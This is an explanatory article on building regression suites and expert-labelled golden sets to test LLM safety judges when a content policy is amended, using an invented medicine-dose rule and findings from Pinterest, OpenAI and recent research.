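# Regression test suites and golden sets for AI safety judges when the policy changes

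## How AI safety judges use written policies, and why each edit needs a test

A safety judge is a language model that reads a written content policy and decides whether a piece of content breaks it. The content can be a user's message, an AI assistant's reply, or a log of what an AI agent did. Platforms use judges to moderate what people post, AI companies use them to screen their own models' outputs, and researchers use them to grade models on safety benchmarks. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that safety evaluation at scale now depends almost entirely on such judges. Each time the people who run a judge edit its policy, they need to know which verdicts changed and whether those were the ones that should have changed. One way to find out is to rerun the judge on a fixed set of cases with known answers.

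### What a judge receives and returns

A judge takes a single block of text as input. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) divides it into three consecutive parts: an instruction that describes the task, the policy, and the content under review. From that text the model produces a probability for each possible label, which in the simplest case means "violation" and "no violation". Everything except the content is the judge prompt, which stays the same from one piece of content to the next. The judge prompt usually also fixes an output format, and it may include a few example posts with their correct verdicts.

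One example is gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that OpenAI released for anyone to download. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), each model takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. Mozilla.ai's software wrapper for the models, documented in *gpt-oss-safeguard*, puts the policy in the system message, which holds standing instructions, and adds a line telling the model to end its reply with VIOLATION or SAFE.

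### From retraining a classifier to editing a prompt

Before language models could do this work, policy staff wrote guidelines, human annotators labelled posts according to them, and engineers trained a classifier on the labels, as Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) describe in *Policy-as-Prompt*, a paper from Spotify. Such a classifier has no access to the policy itself. As OpenAI points out, it infers a boundary from thousands of examples, so a new rule requires new training. *Policy-as-Prompt* adds that relabelling the old examples after a rule change is often impractical, which leaves the training data partly out of date.

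In the newer approach, which Palla and colleagues call policy-as-prompt, the policy text goes straight into the judge prompt, so changing a rule means editing text. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), this cuts the time a policy change takes from months to hours. The post also describes a way to check the policy. Policy experts choose and label a small number of examples, which OpenAI called a golden set. The model labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. The experts then review the disagreements, ask the model for its reasoning, and clarify the policy where it is ambiguous. They repeat this until they are satisfied with the policy.

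By 2025 OpenAI was also editing policies on live products. It often launches a model with strict policies, which an internal judge named Safety Reasoner applies, and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks in use. OpenAI acknowledges that the older method, training classifiers on labels, can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard when there are tens of thousands of good labels. Judging by reasoning also uses a lot of compute, up to 16% of the total in some launches before October 2025.

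### One sentence, every verdict

The old pipeline was slow, but it produced a large labelled dataset. Palla and colleagues observe that the number of labels reduced the effect of individual mistakes, and that policy-as-prompt has no such layer between the policy writer and the verdict. If the writer phrases a sentence badly, the judge applies it from the next message onward. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that editing one sentence can reconfigure moderation, but a careful team can adapt only as fast as it can evaluate and try out the new prompt.

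Editing a rule about medicines can also change verdicts on other content, because a typical policy has many rules and the model processes all of them for every verdict. Applying several rules at once is hard even without edits. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test that put several policies in one prompt and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the golden set under all of them. The larger model was correct 46.3% of the time.

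Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, report how badly a sensible edit can turn out. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, 68 invented applications for a spacecraft certificate, under a rule with exceptions nested inside exceptions. The model got 61 right. All seven errors were wrongful refusals, so the researchers rewrote the prompt to make the model check each exemption separately. Wrongful refusals fell from seven to four. But the model now also approved 20 applications that it should have refused, a mistake it had not made once before, and its score dropped to 44 out of 68. Anyone who had retested only the seven failures would have called the edit an improvement. (The researchers work for a company that sells a rule engine as the alternative, and these were eligibility decisions, not moderation. Neither fact makes the 20 new errors go away.)

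### Regression testing

Software engineers have long had this problem, and their answer is regression testing: after changing a program, they run it again on cases that it used to handle correctly. Suppose a shop's website has a small program that works out postage. The programmer keeps three parcels on file, each with its right answer:

- 1 kg: 4 euros
- 5 kg: 9 euros
- 40 kg: refused, too heavy

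Later the shop decides to offer free postage on orders above 100 euros. The programmer adds the new rule and runs the three parcels through the program again, with the heavy one now part of a 150-euro order. If the program accepts the 40 kg parcel with free postage, the new rule has overridden the weight limit, and the programmer finds out before any customer does. This is called a regression because the program has gone backwards on something it used to do correctly. The testers' glossary quoted in imbus' *regression testing* defines the purpose of these tests as finding defects in the areas that nobody meant to change.

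The simplest approach is to rerun every case every time. Yoo and Harman (2010) call this retest-all in their survey of regression testing. They warn that test suites grow along with the software until a full rerun may require too many resources. With a judge, each case needs at least one call to a language model.

For safety judges, the parcels are pieces of content and the right answers are expert verdicts. From here on, a golden set means a collection of cases whose correct verdicts policy experts have settled under a named version of the policy. The version is named because a verdict is correct only relative to a particular policy text. A regression suite is a golden set together with the rules for when to rerun it and what counts as passing.

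### When the right answers move

The free-postage rule didn't change any of the three right answers, and ordinary regression testing relies on right answers staying the same. An amendment is a policy edit meant to change some verdicts, so that assumption no longer holds. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, explain why judges differ in this respect from most uses of a language model. Rewording the prompt for an arithmetic problem doesn't change the answer, but the policy in a judge prompt defines the correct verdict, so editing the policy can change which verdict is correct.

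Software testing has a milder version of the same problem. The textbook chapter *Regression Testing* notes that some tests become obsolete when engineers modify or remove the feature they cover, and NASA's software engineering handbook tells teams to update their suites regularly for new features and changes. This upkeep is more central for a safety judge because a policy amendment is meant to change the judge's answers.

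An invented example will serve from here to the end. A company has a policy for its AI assistant with rules on many subjects, among them threats and medicines. Version 1 of the medicine rule says that a reply which states a specific dose of a prescription medicine is a violation. Users complain that the assistant will not repeat what is printed on the leaflet in the box. Version 2 therefore exempts doses within the range printed in the medicine's official patient leaflet. Take an imaginary medicine whose leaflet gives a range of 10 to 40 mg a day, and three replies from the assistant:

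| Reply | Version 1 | Version 2 | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a dose of 20 mg a day | Violation | No violation | Expected-flip |
| States a dose of 80 mg a day | Violation | Violation | Expected-stable, near |
| Threatens to hurt the user | Violation | Violation | Expected-stable, remote |

The 20 mg reply is an expected-flip case because its correct verdict differs between the two versions. The other two are expected-stable because their correct verdict is the same under both. The 80 mg reply is a near case, since it closely resembles what the amendment covers and a judge that applies the amendment too loosely could easily allow it. The threat is a remote case because it has nothing to do with medicines. If its verdict changes, the edit has done damage in a part of the policy that its writer was probably not thinking about.

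The postage programmer's rule requires every old answer to come out as before. Under that rule, a judge that perfectly applies version 2 would fail on the 20 mg reply, while one that ignores the amendment would pass on all three. So the suite has to check that verdicts change on the expected-flip cases and stay the same on the rest, and somebody has to decide beforehand which cases belong in each group.

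A policy edit can change the correct label for a large share of cases. For *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test collection of 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Twenty expert moderators labelled the posts for hostility between men and women on a four-step scale from safe to high risk. Experts also defined four exemptions, much as version 2 adds one to the dose rule. Applying them changed the correct label of 10,000 posts, a fifth of the total. A judge that applied the new policy perfectly would score 80% against the old labels, the same score that a judge applying the old policy perfectly would get against the new labels. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these two judges, so the team also needs a record of which labels changed.

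Lu and colleagues also tested a general-purpose model with the policy in its prompt. The model was already weak before the policy was revised, and the revision made it worse mainly on posts at the middle risk level, where the share it correctly identified fell from 53.0% to 43.5%. For safe posts, that share barely changed.

### Four things that can change

An amendment changes the policy's meaning, which can shift a judge's verdicts. Verdicts can also shift when the policy's wording, the judging model, or the incoming content changes. A fixed suite is informative about each of these three to a different degree.

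When an edit changes the policy's meaning, a rerun shows whether the judge's verdict changed on the 20 mg reply and stayed the same on the 80 mg reply and the threat. The verdict on the 20 mg reply may well not change, since Alloula and colleagues found that judges often keep to the boundary they learned in training. Until experts relabel the cases under version 2, the suite still measures agreement with version 1. A rerun also can't establish that exempting leaflet doses was wise.

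A policy's wording can change while its meaning stays the same, as when somebody turns the medicine rule into bullet points or moves the leaflet exemption to the top of the page. Every case is expected-stable under such an equivalent rewrite, so the old answer key applies in full and the postage programmer's rule works again. Some verdicts will change anyway. Part of that change is jitter, the share of verdicts that change when the identical prompt runs a second time, and part is a real effect of the phrasing, which Weng and colleagues measured. An amendment always changes the wording too, so if the verdict on the threat changes under version 2, the cause may be the phrasing or jitter.

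The judge model can change while the policy stays the same. The answer key still holds, and a suite is most useful in this case because nobody can predict from a version number how the new model will behave. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) kept the prompts fixed and compared older and newer versions of three model families as graders of machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, although many people expect newer judges to be stricter. The newer Gemma looked stricter on one set of proposals but not clearly so on another. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, but it still wrote comments specific to each proposal, so a person skimming its explanations would have noticed nothing wrong. About 200 calls on a frozen set of cases were enough to distinguish these failures. The graders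 gave numerical scores rather than safety verdicts, but a moderation judge could fail in a similar way by answering "no violation" to nearly everything.

Sometimes a model changes without an announcement. Between March and April 2026, Simpson and colleagues saw OpenAI's GPT-5.4 improve from 96.6% to 100% on a set of insurance questions, with the same prompt, test software and model name. Without a fixed set of questions, they would not have known about the improvement, and they would have missed a decline too.

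A fixed suite helps least when incoming content changes. Suppose users start calling the imaginary medicine by a nickname, the assistant adopts it, and the judge does not recognise that a reply about "two blues a day" states a dose. No case in the suite contains the nickname, so only new cases can expose the gap. Alloula and colleagues collected 194 English prompts built around slang and events from after July 2024, close to when the training data of the judges they tested ended. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed violations and false alarms) by 0.06 on average, a relative gain of about a tenth.

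A fixed suite still helps rule out causes. If the share of live replies that the judge marks as violations doubles overnight but its verdicts on the suite match last week's, the cause is more likely to be the traffic than the judge. This reasoning fails when a team changes several things at once. Palla and colleagues point out how hard it is to tell whether an unwanted verdict comes from the policy's language, the model's interpretation of it, or a combination of the two. A company that introduces version 2 of the policy and a new judge model on the same day will not know which one changed the verdicts. Running version 1 on the new model first, and comparing the results with the version 1 labels, takes one extra pass through the suite and separates the two effects.

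## Collecting and labelling the cases

A team builds its first golden set under its existing policy, which for the medicine rule is version 1. It lists the policy's clauses, collects cases for each one and asks experts to label the cases independently. The experts then settle their disagreements, and the team records the results.

### From clauses to cases

The list of policy clauses comes before the cases because it shows what the golden set has to cover. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for moderating images with text, follows this order. It draws its rules and exceptions from the public policies of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok, and keeps only statements that set a condition that can decide a case, which excludes procedural rules and legal boilerplate.

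Version 1 of the medicine rule has three conditions: the reply must state a dose, the dose must be specific, and the medicine must need a prescription. Each condition needs cases that meet it and cases that don't. "The usual dose is 20 mg a day" violates the rule if the medicine needs a prescription, but not if anyone can buy it off the shelf. A reply that tells the user to follow the doctor's instructions is not a violation. "Half a tablet" is harder to label, and if the experts can't agree on whether it is a specific dose, the rule has a gap.

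Besides borderline cases, the set needs ordinary content, such as answers about side effects, because false alarms there would affect far more users than mistakes on unusual cases like the half tablet. It also needs severe content, such as a reply that recommends a dangerous dose for a child, even if nobody has seen the assistant produce one. The number of cases per policy clause depends on how small a change the team wants to detect.

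### Functional tests and minimal pairs

Researchers were writing test cases behaviour by behaviour before language models became judges. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took the idea from software engineering, where testers often check what a program does with given inputs and ignore how it works inside. Their method, CheckList, is a grid with language abilities such as negation down the side and three types of test across the top:

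- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. On one set of sentences built around negation, such as "I didn't love the food", Google's commercial sentiment analyser failed 76.4% of the time.
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as the place name in a tweet, and checks that the output stays the same.
- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. After the tester adds "You are lame" to a tweet aimed at an airline, the sentiment score should not become more positive.

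In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. CheckList's invariance and directional tests resemble expected-stable and expected-flip cases, except that they change the content, while an amendment changes only the policy.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) applied the approach to hate speech detectors. The team reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate, and listed 59 behaviours to test. They kept 29, leaving out behaviours such as hateful humour, where people disagree about the right answer. Eighteen of the tests cover ways of expressing hate, and the other eleven cover harmless content that resembles it. The team wrote each harmless case by changing a hateful one as little as possible. For example, they changed "I hate immigrants"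 to "I love immigrants", and the two cases form a minimal pair. Gardner and colleagues (2020) used the name "contrast sets" for groups of test cases made by small edits that usually change the right answer.

The harmless contrasts exposed a failure that an overall score can hide. Perspective, a detector from Google's Jigsaw unit, correctly labelled 98.6% of explicit statements of hatred but only 15.6% of posts that quoted hate in order to condemn it. Language models later showed the same weakness. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama 3 misjudged about 94% of the posts that quoted hate to condemn it, against 5% of those that expressed hate with a slur. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) still uses HateCheck to test four current models, and derives 2,046 linked pairs of cases from it. The two cases have different correct labels in 600 of these pairs and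 the same label in the other 1,446.

Two newer benchmarks are closer to what is needed for testing a policy-reading judge. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026) contains 4,875 pairs for testing medical guardrails. Each pair has a violating text and a compliant one, on the same clinical topic and of similar length (in one of its four datasets the averages are 123.5 and 123.8 characters). A judge that flags every mention of a medicine would get only one text in each pair right. These pairs are less closely matched than HateCheck's, though. The two texts can differ in many words, so a failure doesn't show which difference caused it.

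*SafePyramid* (2026) varies the policy instead. It pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three policies: one with plain rules, one that adds exceptions and conditions, and one written in an unfamiliar framework. The correct answer is the list of rules that the conversation breaks, which averages 5.5 to 6.8 rules depending on the policy level. A team can borrow these designs but not the labels, which are correct only under the benchmarks' own policies.

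### Sources of cases and their biases

No single source supplies every kind of case, and each one leaves something out.

| Source | What it is good for | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | Content as users and assistants really write it | A random draw contains few violations |
| Appeals | False alarms | Violations that the judge missed rarely appear, because nobody appeals against being left alone |
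| Incidents | Severe failures that got past the judge | Only failures that somebody noticed |
| Expert-written cases | Both sides of each clause, including events that have not happened yet | Neat wording, and only what the experts thought of |
| Model-written cases | Many variations at low cost | The model's own habits, and gaps where it refuses to write |

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains why Pinterest doesn't rely on user reports to find violations in live traffic. People under-report many harms, and some don't report content that they went looking for. Across Pinterest's policies, confirmed reports correlate only weakly with how much violating content users see. Reports would miss many violations of the medicine rule, since a user who asked for a dose and got one has no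 reason to complain.

Expert-written cases can be repetitive. Röttger and colleagues produced 3,495 of their original 3,901 cases by filling in 460 templates, so a detector that mishandles one template may fail many cases for a single reason. The average case was under nine words long. Outside specialists can help a team think of more kinds of cases. Common Sense Media and everyone.ai helped refine the edge cases to consider in evaluation for OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), a set of policies written as judge prompts.

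Models are good at producing borderline cases if the prompt gives them specific material. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) showed a model two rival policies and asked for situations that comply with one and violate the other, which forces the model to use the fine differences between them. A person still needs to check the results, because models can change what a case tests. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a version of HateCheck for Southeast Asian languages, cites earlier work in which models that wrote tests unchecked tended to shift the intent of a case slightly. Even a slight shift can spoil a minimal pair. For example, a model asked for a reply that states a dose might write "your doctor may suggest around 20 mg", and an expert then has to decide whether the case still tests the clause.

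A model used to check labels can miss most of the doubtful ones even if it agrees with people on most cases. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) tested models as checkers on grammar benchmarks, where each pair has one acceptable sentence and one unacceptable one. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs, and for 19 of the pairs at most half of them chose the sentence that the benchmark marks as acceptable. Models that picked the better sentence agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did, but they caught only 9% to 20% of the doubtful labels, while a single person caught 47%. A checker could score well by almost never objecting, because most labels were right.

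The models' objections were also biased towards difficult pairs. Among pairs that people accepted, ten other language models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those that the main model filter flagged than on those it passed. Deleting every flagged pair raised the ten models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random. A team that lets a model remove "doubtful" cases from a golden set would probably lose some of the cases that its judge is most likely to get wrong. Grammar is very different from safety policy, but here too the checker and the judge are both language models, and they may well make the same mistakes.

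### Expert labels and agreement

At least two experts should label each case without seeing each other's verdicts or the judge's. If they discuss the case first, their agreement is weak evidence that the policy is clear. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026), highly trained specialists create the labels and settle disputed ones. Ordinary reviewers are cheaper but less accurate. On Pinterest's golden set for adult content, the majority vote of three non-experts was 3.6 percentage points more accurate than a single non-expert, but it still only approximates the expert labels.

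Tian and colleagues measure agreement between labellers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Suppose two experts label 100 replies under the medicine rule. Both choose "violation" for 40 and "no violation" for 45, so p_o is 0.85. The first expert chose "violation" 50 times and the second 45 times. By chance, both would choose "violation" in 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5% of cases and "no violation" in 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5%. So p_e is 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

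Kappa depends heavily on how common violations are. Suppose the experts label another 100 replies, almost all of them harmless. Each expert labels 6 replies as violations, and they agree on 2 violations and 90 harmless replies. They now agree on 92% of cases, more than before, but they would agree on 88.7% by chance, so kappa falls to 0.29. The same experts applying the same rule equally well may therefore get a low kappa on a random sample of traffic and a high one on a balanced golden set.

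At Pinterest, low agreement between labellers, measured by kappa, triggers a review because it suggests that the policy is ambiguous or the training has failed. High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right. Tian and colleagues point out that labellers can all consistently make the same mistake, which shows up only when somebody compares their labels with the experts' labels. There are no more authoritative labels to check the experts against, so the people who wrote the policy have to say what they meant.

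When two experts disagree, they first compare reasons. Often one of them has overlooked a clause, and the case is settled quickly. If they still disagree, a third expert can decide, as happens in *RuleSafe-VL* for disputes over where one rule ends and another begins. But a casting vote can hide a problem with the policy. If the third expert just prefers one reading of "specific dose", a judge that chooses the other will be marked wrong. It is better to ask the policy's owner to clarify the rule, and to mark the case as contested until that happens.

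Röttger and colleagues deleted their unclear cases instead. Five annotators labelled each of the 3,901 cases, and on 22 of them fewer than four agreed with the intended label. The team removed those 22 and all other cases from the same templates, 173 in total. That makes sense for a public benchmark, which needs one clear answer per case. A team that maintains a policy should leave its contested cases out of the score but keep them, because they show where the policy needs work.

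### What to record for each case

A bare verdict is of little use a year later, when the expert who gave it has left and the policy has changed. Here is a full record for one invented case, the 20 mg reply, under version 1:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Content | "The usual dose is 20 mg a day." |
| Context | An adult user asked the assistant how much of the medicine people normally take |
| Verdict | Violation |
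| Deciding clause | Medicine rule: states a specific dose of a prescription medicine |
| Policy version | 1 |
| Reason | The reply gives an exact daily amount, and the medicine needs a prescription |
| Severity | Low, because the dose is within the leaflet's range of 10 to 40 mg |
| Source | Appeal against a blocked reply |
| Date | 12 January 2026 |
| Contested | No; two experts independently chose "violation" |

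The context matters because "20 mg a day" would be harmless if the user had asked about a medicine that needs no prescription. The deciding clause lets the team find every case that an amendment might affect, and it helps them spot a judge that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. Severity is separate from the verdict because a leaflet dose and a dangerous dose for a child both break version 1, but missing the second is much worse.

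Tian and colleagues tie every label to a version of the policy that nobody can alter, and they publish each edition of the golden set the same way. When version 2 of the medicine rule arrives, the experts can add a new verdict next to the old one instead of overwriting it.

### Measuring coverage at Pinterest

A golden set can contain thousands of cases and still miss whole kinds of content. To check for this, Tian and colleagues use a model that turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar numbers. A second model sorts the embeddings into 256 clusters. Semantic coverage is the share of clusters that contain at least one case from the golden set, so a set with cases in 192 clusters has 75% coverage.

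New candidates come from sources such as user reports and random samples of what people view. Another model uses each candidate's embedding to estimate the probability that the golden set already contains a similar item. The candidates with the lowest probability go to the experts first, so that expensive expert time goes to content the set lacks. After each update, the system recalculates coverage and uses the result to guide the next round.

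This method can miss a needed case for the medicine rule. The replies that state 20 mg and 80 mg differ by one digit and would almost certainly fall into the same cluster. Once the set contains one of them, the sampler is unlikely to pick the other, even though this pair is the most important one for a judge to tell apart under version 2. Checking cluster coverage can reveal missing topics, but the team has to go back to its list of clauses to find missing sides of a rule.

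Pinterest also measures how far the mix of content in the golden set departs from live traffic. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares each of the two mixes with their average, M:

JSD = ½ KL(golden set, M) + ½ KL(traffic, M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how unrepresentative the golden set is by comparing its mix of clusters with the mix in traffic. It is the average of two Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences, each comparing one of the mixes with the average of both. KL adds up P × log₂(P / Q) over all clusters, where P is a cluster's share in the mix and Q its share in the average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no cluster in common. For example, if the only clusters are medicines and everything else, and medicines make up 1% of traffic and 50% of the golden set, the divergence is about 0.28. Such a difference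 is not a defect in itself, because Pinterest deliberately collects more rare content and edge cases than users normally see.

A golden set should not be used to estimate how common violations are, because the team chose what share of its cases would be violations. Dobi and colleagues measure prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, on a separate daily sample. That sample also favours risky content, but they know each item's probability of selection and can correct for it by counting an item half as much if it was twice as likely to be selected. Cases that experts made up or that arrived through appeals have no such probability, so no correction can make the golden set representative of live traffic.

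Error rates can mislead in the same way. In a golden set of 500 violations and 500 harmless cases, a judge that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000 would flag 450 violations and perhaps one harmless case. If only one view in 1,000 of live traffic went to a violation, the same judge would correctly flag 900 out of a million views and wrongly flag 999, so more than half of its flags would be false. Dobi and colleagues add that error rates may also differ between a conveniently chosen set and live traffic, for instance if widely viewed content is harder to judge. They therefore send a random part of the daily sample to human reviewers.

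### Binocular labelling

Since experts are expensive, it would help to find the unclear rules before they start labelling. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe a method called binocular labelling that tries to do this. CoPE is a small judge model, and its developers needed policies with as little ambiguity as possible to train it. They wrote each policy in a fixed format: a definition, a list of what violates it, a list of exceptions, and borderline examples. Then they tested the wording as follows:

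1. A language model rewrites the policy in different words while keeping its meaning, and a person tidies up the result.
2. An automated labelling system built on GPT-4 labels a batch of content under the rewritten policy, then labels the same batch under the original.
3. People set aside every item that got the same verdict twice. They read only the mismatches and choose the verdict that better fits the original policy.
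4. They revise the original to clear up whatever caused the mismatches, and repeat the process with a new rewrite.

The team stopped when the F1 score between the two sets of labels was above 0.9. A rewrite of the medicine rule might change "states a specific dose" to "gives an exact amount to take". If "half a tablet" violates one wording but not the other, somebody will notice that the rule needs a definition.

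Chakrabarti and colleagues report that the method saved a great deal of reading, but they didn't test whether the mismatches were the same cases that divide human experts. An experiment by Weng and colleagues gives reason to doubt that they were. It gave judges reworded policies that three annotators had certified as equivalent, and verdicts changed about as often on clear cases as on all cases, which suggests that rewording doesn't mainly affect ambiguous ones. Rewording changed 3.3% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on clear cases beyond jitter, against 3.6% on clear and ambiguous cases together, and the figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 were 3.7% and 3.6%. About a tenth of the cases in the source benchmark were ambiguous, meaning that their strict and lenient human labels differed. If clear and ambiguous cases are equally likely to change, about nine in ten mismatches in an ordinary batch would be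 clear cases.

Those mismatches still have some value because they reveal wording that the model misinterprets, but other models may not have the same problem. For any two judges that Weng and colleagues compared, fewer than a fifth of the cases that changed for either one changed for both. After four rounds of revision, a team could have a policy that suits GPT-4 but is no clearer to people or other models.

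Binocular labelling can also miss a real ambiguity. A faithful rewrite keeps the gaps of the original, and a model may fill a gap the same way each time. If it always treats "half a tablet" as a specific dose, the two sets of labels will agree even where the experts would have disagreed. This becomes more likely as judges improve. GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest model that Weng and colleagues tested, showed no changes from equivalent rewording beyond its jitter. CoPE's own results suggest that passing the test doesn't rule out inconsistent labels. In internal tests, its F1 score was 0.73 on harassment and at least 0.88 on the other categories that the paper reports separately. Its developers could not tell whether inconsistent data or the difficulty of the subject caused the low score.

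Another approach is to vary the reader instead of the wording. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) measures a rule's ambiguity by how much verdicts on a given case vary across a panel of reasonable interpreters. Dong and colleagues use a similar score, 4x(1 − x), where x is the average judgment that the policy permits the case. The score is 0 if everyone agrees, 0.36 if 27 of 30 people are on one side, and 1 if they split evenly. The researchers had a language model play 30 stakeholders and compared its scores with those from real people on 20 campus speech policies, finding a moderate correlation of 0.48. Asking a model directly to rate a policy's ambiguity did much worse. Political opponents disagree for reasons that trained policy experts may not share, so even a perfect simulation of the public could mispredict where experts will split.

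A team can use binocular labelling to decide which cases experts read first, but not to certify that a rule is clear. The team should run both wordings through two or three different models, several times each, and count the mismatches for each clause. Ten mismatches on "specific dose" are better evidence of an unclear rule than ten scattered across the policy. The experts should also label a small random sample of the cases where every run gave the same label. If they disagree on many of those too, the agreement came from the models' shared tendencies and the rule still needs rewriting.

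## Deciding which verdicts should change and which should not

When version 2 of the medicine rule takes effect, every label in the golden set still reflects version 1. The team has to work out which labels the amendment changes before anyone runs the new judge.

### Relabelling under the new text

The work goes in this order:

1. The policy's owner writes down the amendment's intended effect in one sentence. For version 2 it might be: "A reply that states a dose within the range printed in the medicine's leaflet is no longer a violation, and nothing else changes." The owner also marks the cases that should change as a result.
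2. The experts label the cases independently under the full text of version 2 and then discuss their disagreements, as they did for version 1. While labelling, they don't see the new judge's verdicts, the old labels or the owner's sentence.
3. A colleague compares the new labels with the old ones and sorts the cases into four groups.

A case is expected-flip if its label changes, expected-stable if its label stays the same, and contested if disagreement about the label continues. The fourth group holds cases that no longer apply because the new policy gives them no verdict to check. For example, the company might move all questions about medicines for pets to a separate judge. The team removes those cases from the suite but keeps their records.

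The experts don't see the owner's sentence explaining what the amendment is for, because the judge will receive only the policy text. If they knew what the owner meant, they might label accordingly even where the text fails to express it, and a judge that read the text correctly would then be marked wrong.

Relabelling also turns up old mistakes. Suppose an expert overlooked the word "prescription" in the policy in January and marked a reply about a non-prescription painkiller as a violation. Under version 2, another expert marks it "no violation". This change corrects the first expert's mistake and does not result from the amendment.

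*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for policy-based decisions, separates these two kinds of change. In one case, an account was suspected of abusing a referral scheme. The evidence gave four points to "no violation" and three to misleading advertising, which calls for closing the account. An earlier rule picked the highest score, so the right answer was to take no action. An amended rule gives priority to the category that calls for closure, so the right answer on the same facts is to close the account. The benchmark's stored answer was closure, which was wrong under the earlier rule and became right under the amended one, although nobody had edited it.

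To separate label changes caused by the amendment from corrections of old mistakes, the team can ask the experts which words of the amendment changed each label. If they can't point to any, the old label was probably a mistake. The team then corrects the version 1 label as well, and the case is expected-stable.

### Why labels should come before verdicts

Suppose the new judge allows the 80 mg reply because 80 mg appears in the leaflet, where it is part of the warning about overdoses. An expert who reads this explanation before labeling the reply may start to wonder whether "within the range printed in the leaflet" could be stretched that far, an idea that probably would never have occurred to them otherwise. Each error that an expert excuses in this way becomes part of the answer key, which raises the judge's score without making the judge any better.

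Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how strongly suggested labels affect the ones people choose. They hired 410 crowdworkers to assign themes, such as people's reasons for getting vaccinated, to excerpts from community conversations. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by a language model. On the main dataset, the same GPT-4 labels had an average F1 score of 0.47 when the answer key came from the unaided workers and 0.79 when it came from workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

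The suggestions didn't save time either. Unaided workers took 54 seconds per excerpt on average, and those who saw GPT-4's suggestions took between 66 and 79, though they also had to rate the suggestions. Policy experts, whom Schroeder and colleagues didn't test, may be harder to sway than crowdworkers. But nobody has much practice yet with cases close to a new policy boundary, so even experts may find a confident verdict persuasive.

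Old labels can have a similar effect on a model. If the team uses a model to draft version 2 labels, it should leave the version 1 labels out of the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect on industry classification data with human-checked answers. A wrong earlier label in the prompt blocked 48% of the model's error corrections and turned about 10% of its correct judgments into the wrong label. The bias would do the most harm on the expected-flip cases, which matter most, because their old labels are all wrong after an amendment.

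### Pinterest's dual labelling and the policy delta

Before Pinterest changes any judge, its specialists relabel the existing golden set under the new guidelines, as Tian and colleagues describe. Every item then has one label for the old policy and one for the new. The company calls the difference between the two sets of labels the policy delta.

Pinterest draws the delta as a Sankey diagram, with the old labels on the left, the new ones on the right, and connecting bands whose width shows the number of items. For the medicine rule, a narrow band would run from "violation" to "no violation" and none would run the other way. Policy and product staff can study the diagram before engineers edit a prompt. If the crossing band is much wider than they expected, they can withdraw the amendment, having paid only for the labels. Once the new policy is settled, Pinterest scores its judges against the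 new labels alone.

Because the method compares labels that experts gave at different times, a corrected mistake looks the same in the diagram as a real effect of the amendment. Pinterest also publishes no counts with its diagram, so outsiders can't tell how many labels one of its policy updates typically changes. Xiaohongshu reports that a fifth of labels changed in the test by Lu and colleagues, but that test used a benchmark built to study policy changes.

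Statistics offices have more experience with this. When the rules for classifying causes of death change, some countries code a large set of death certificates under both the old and new rules, a practice called bridge coding. For each cause, they divide the number of deaths under the new rules by the number under the old to get a comparability ratio. *Cause-specific mortality time series analysis* reports that the United States and England and Wales have done this for every revision of the international classification since the eighth. The ratios differ between countries, partly because coders interpret the rules differently, so one country can't safely use another's. For the same reason, a platform couldn't safely use another platform's flip rate. Bridge coding also works for new categories, as in *COVID-19 as cause of death*, a study of death certificates in the Netherlands.

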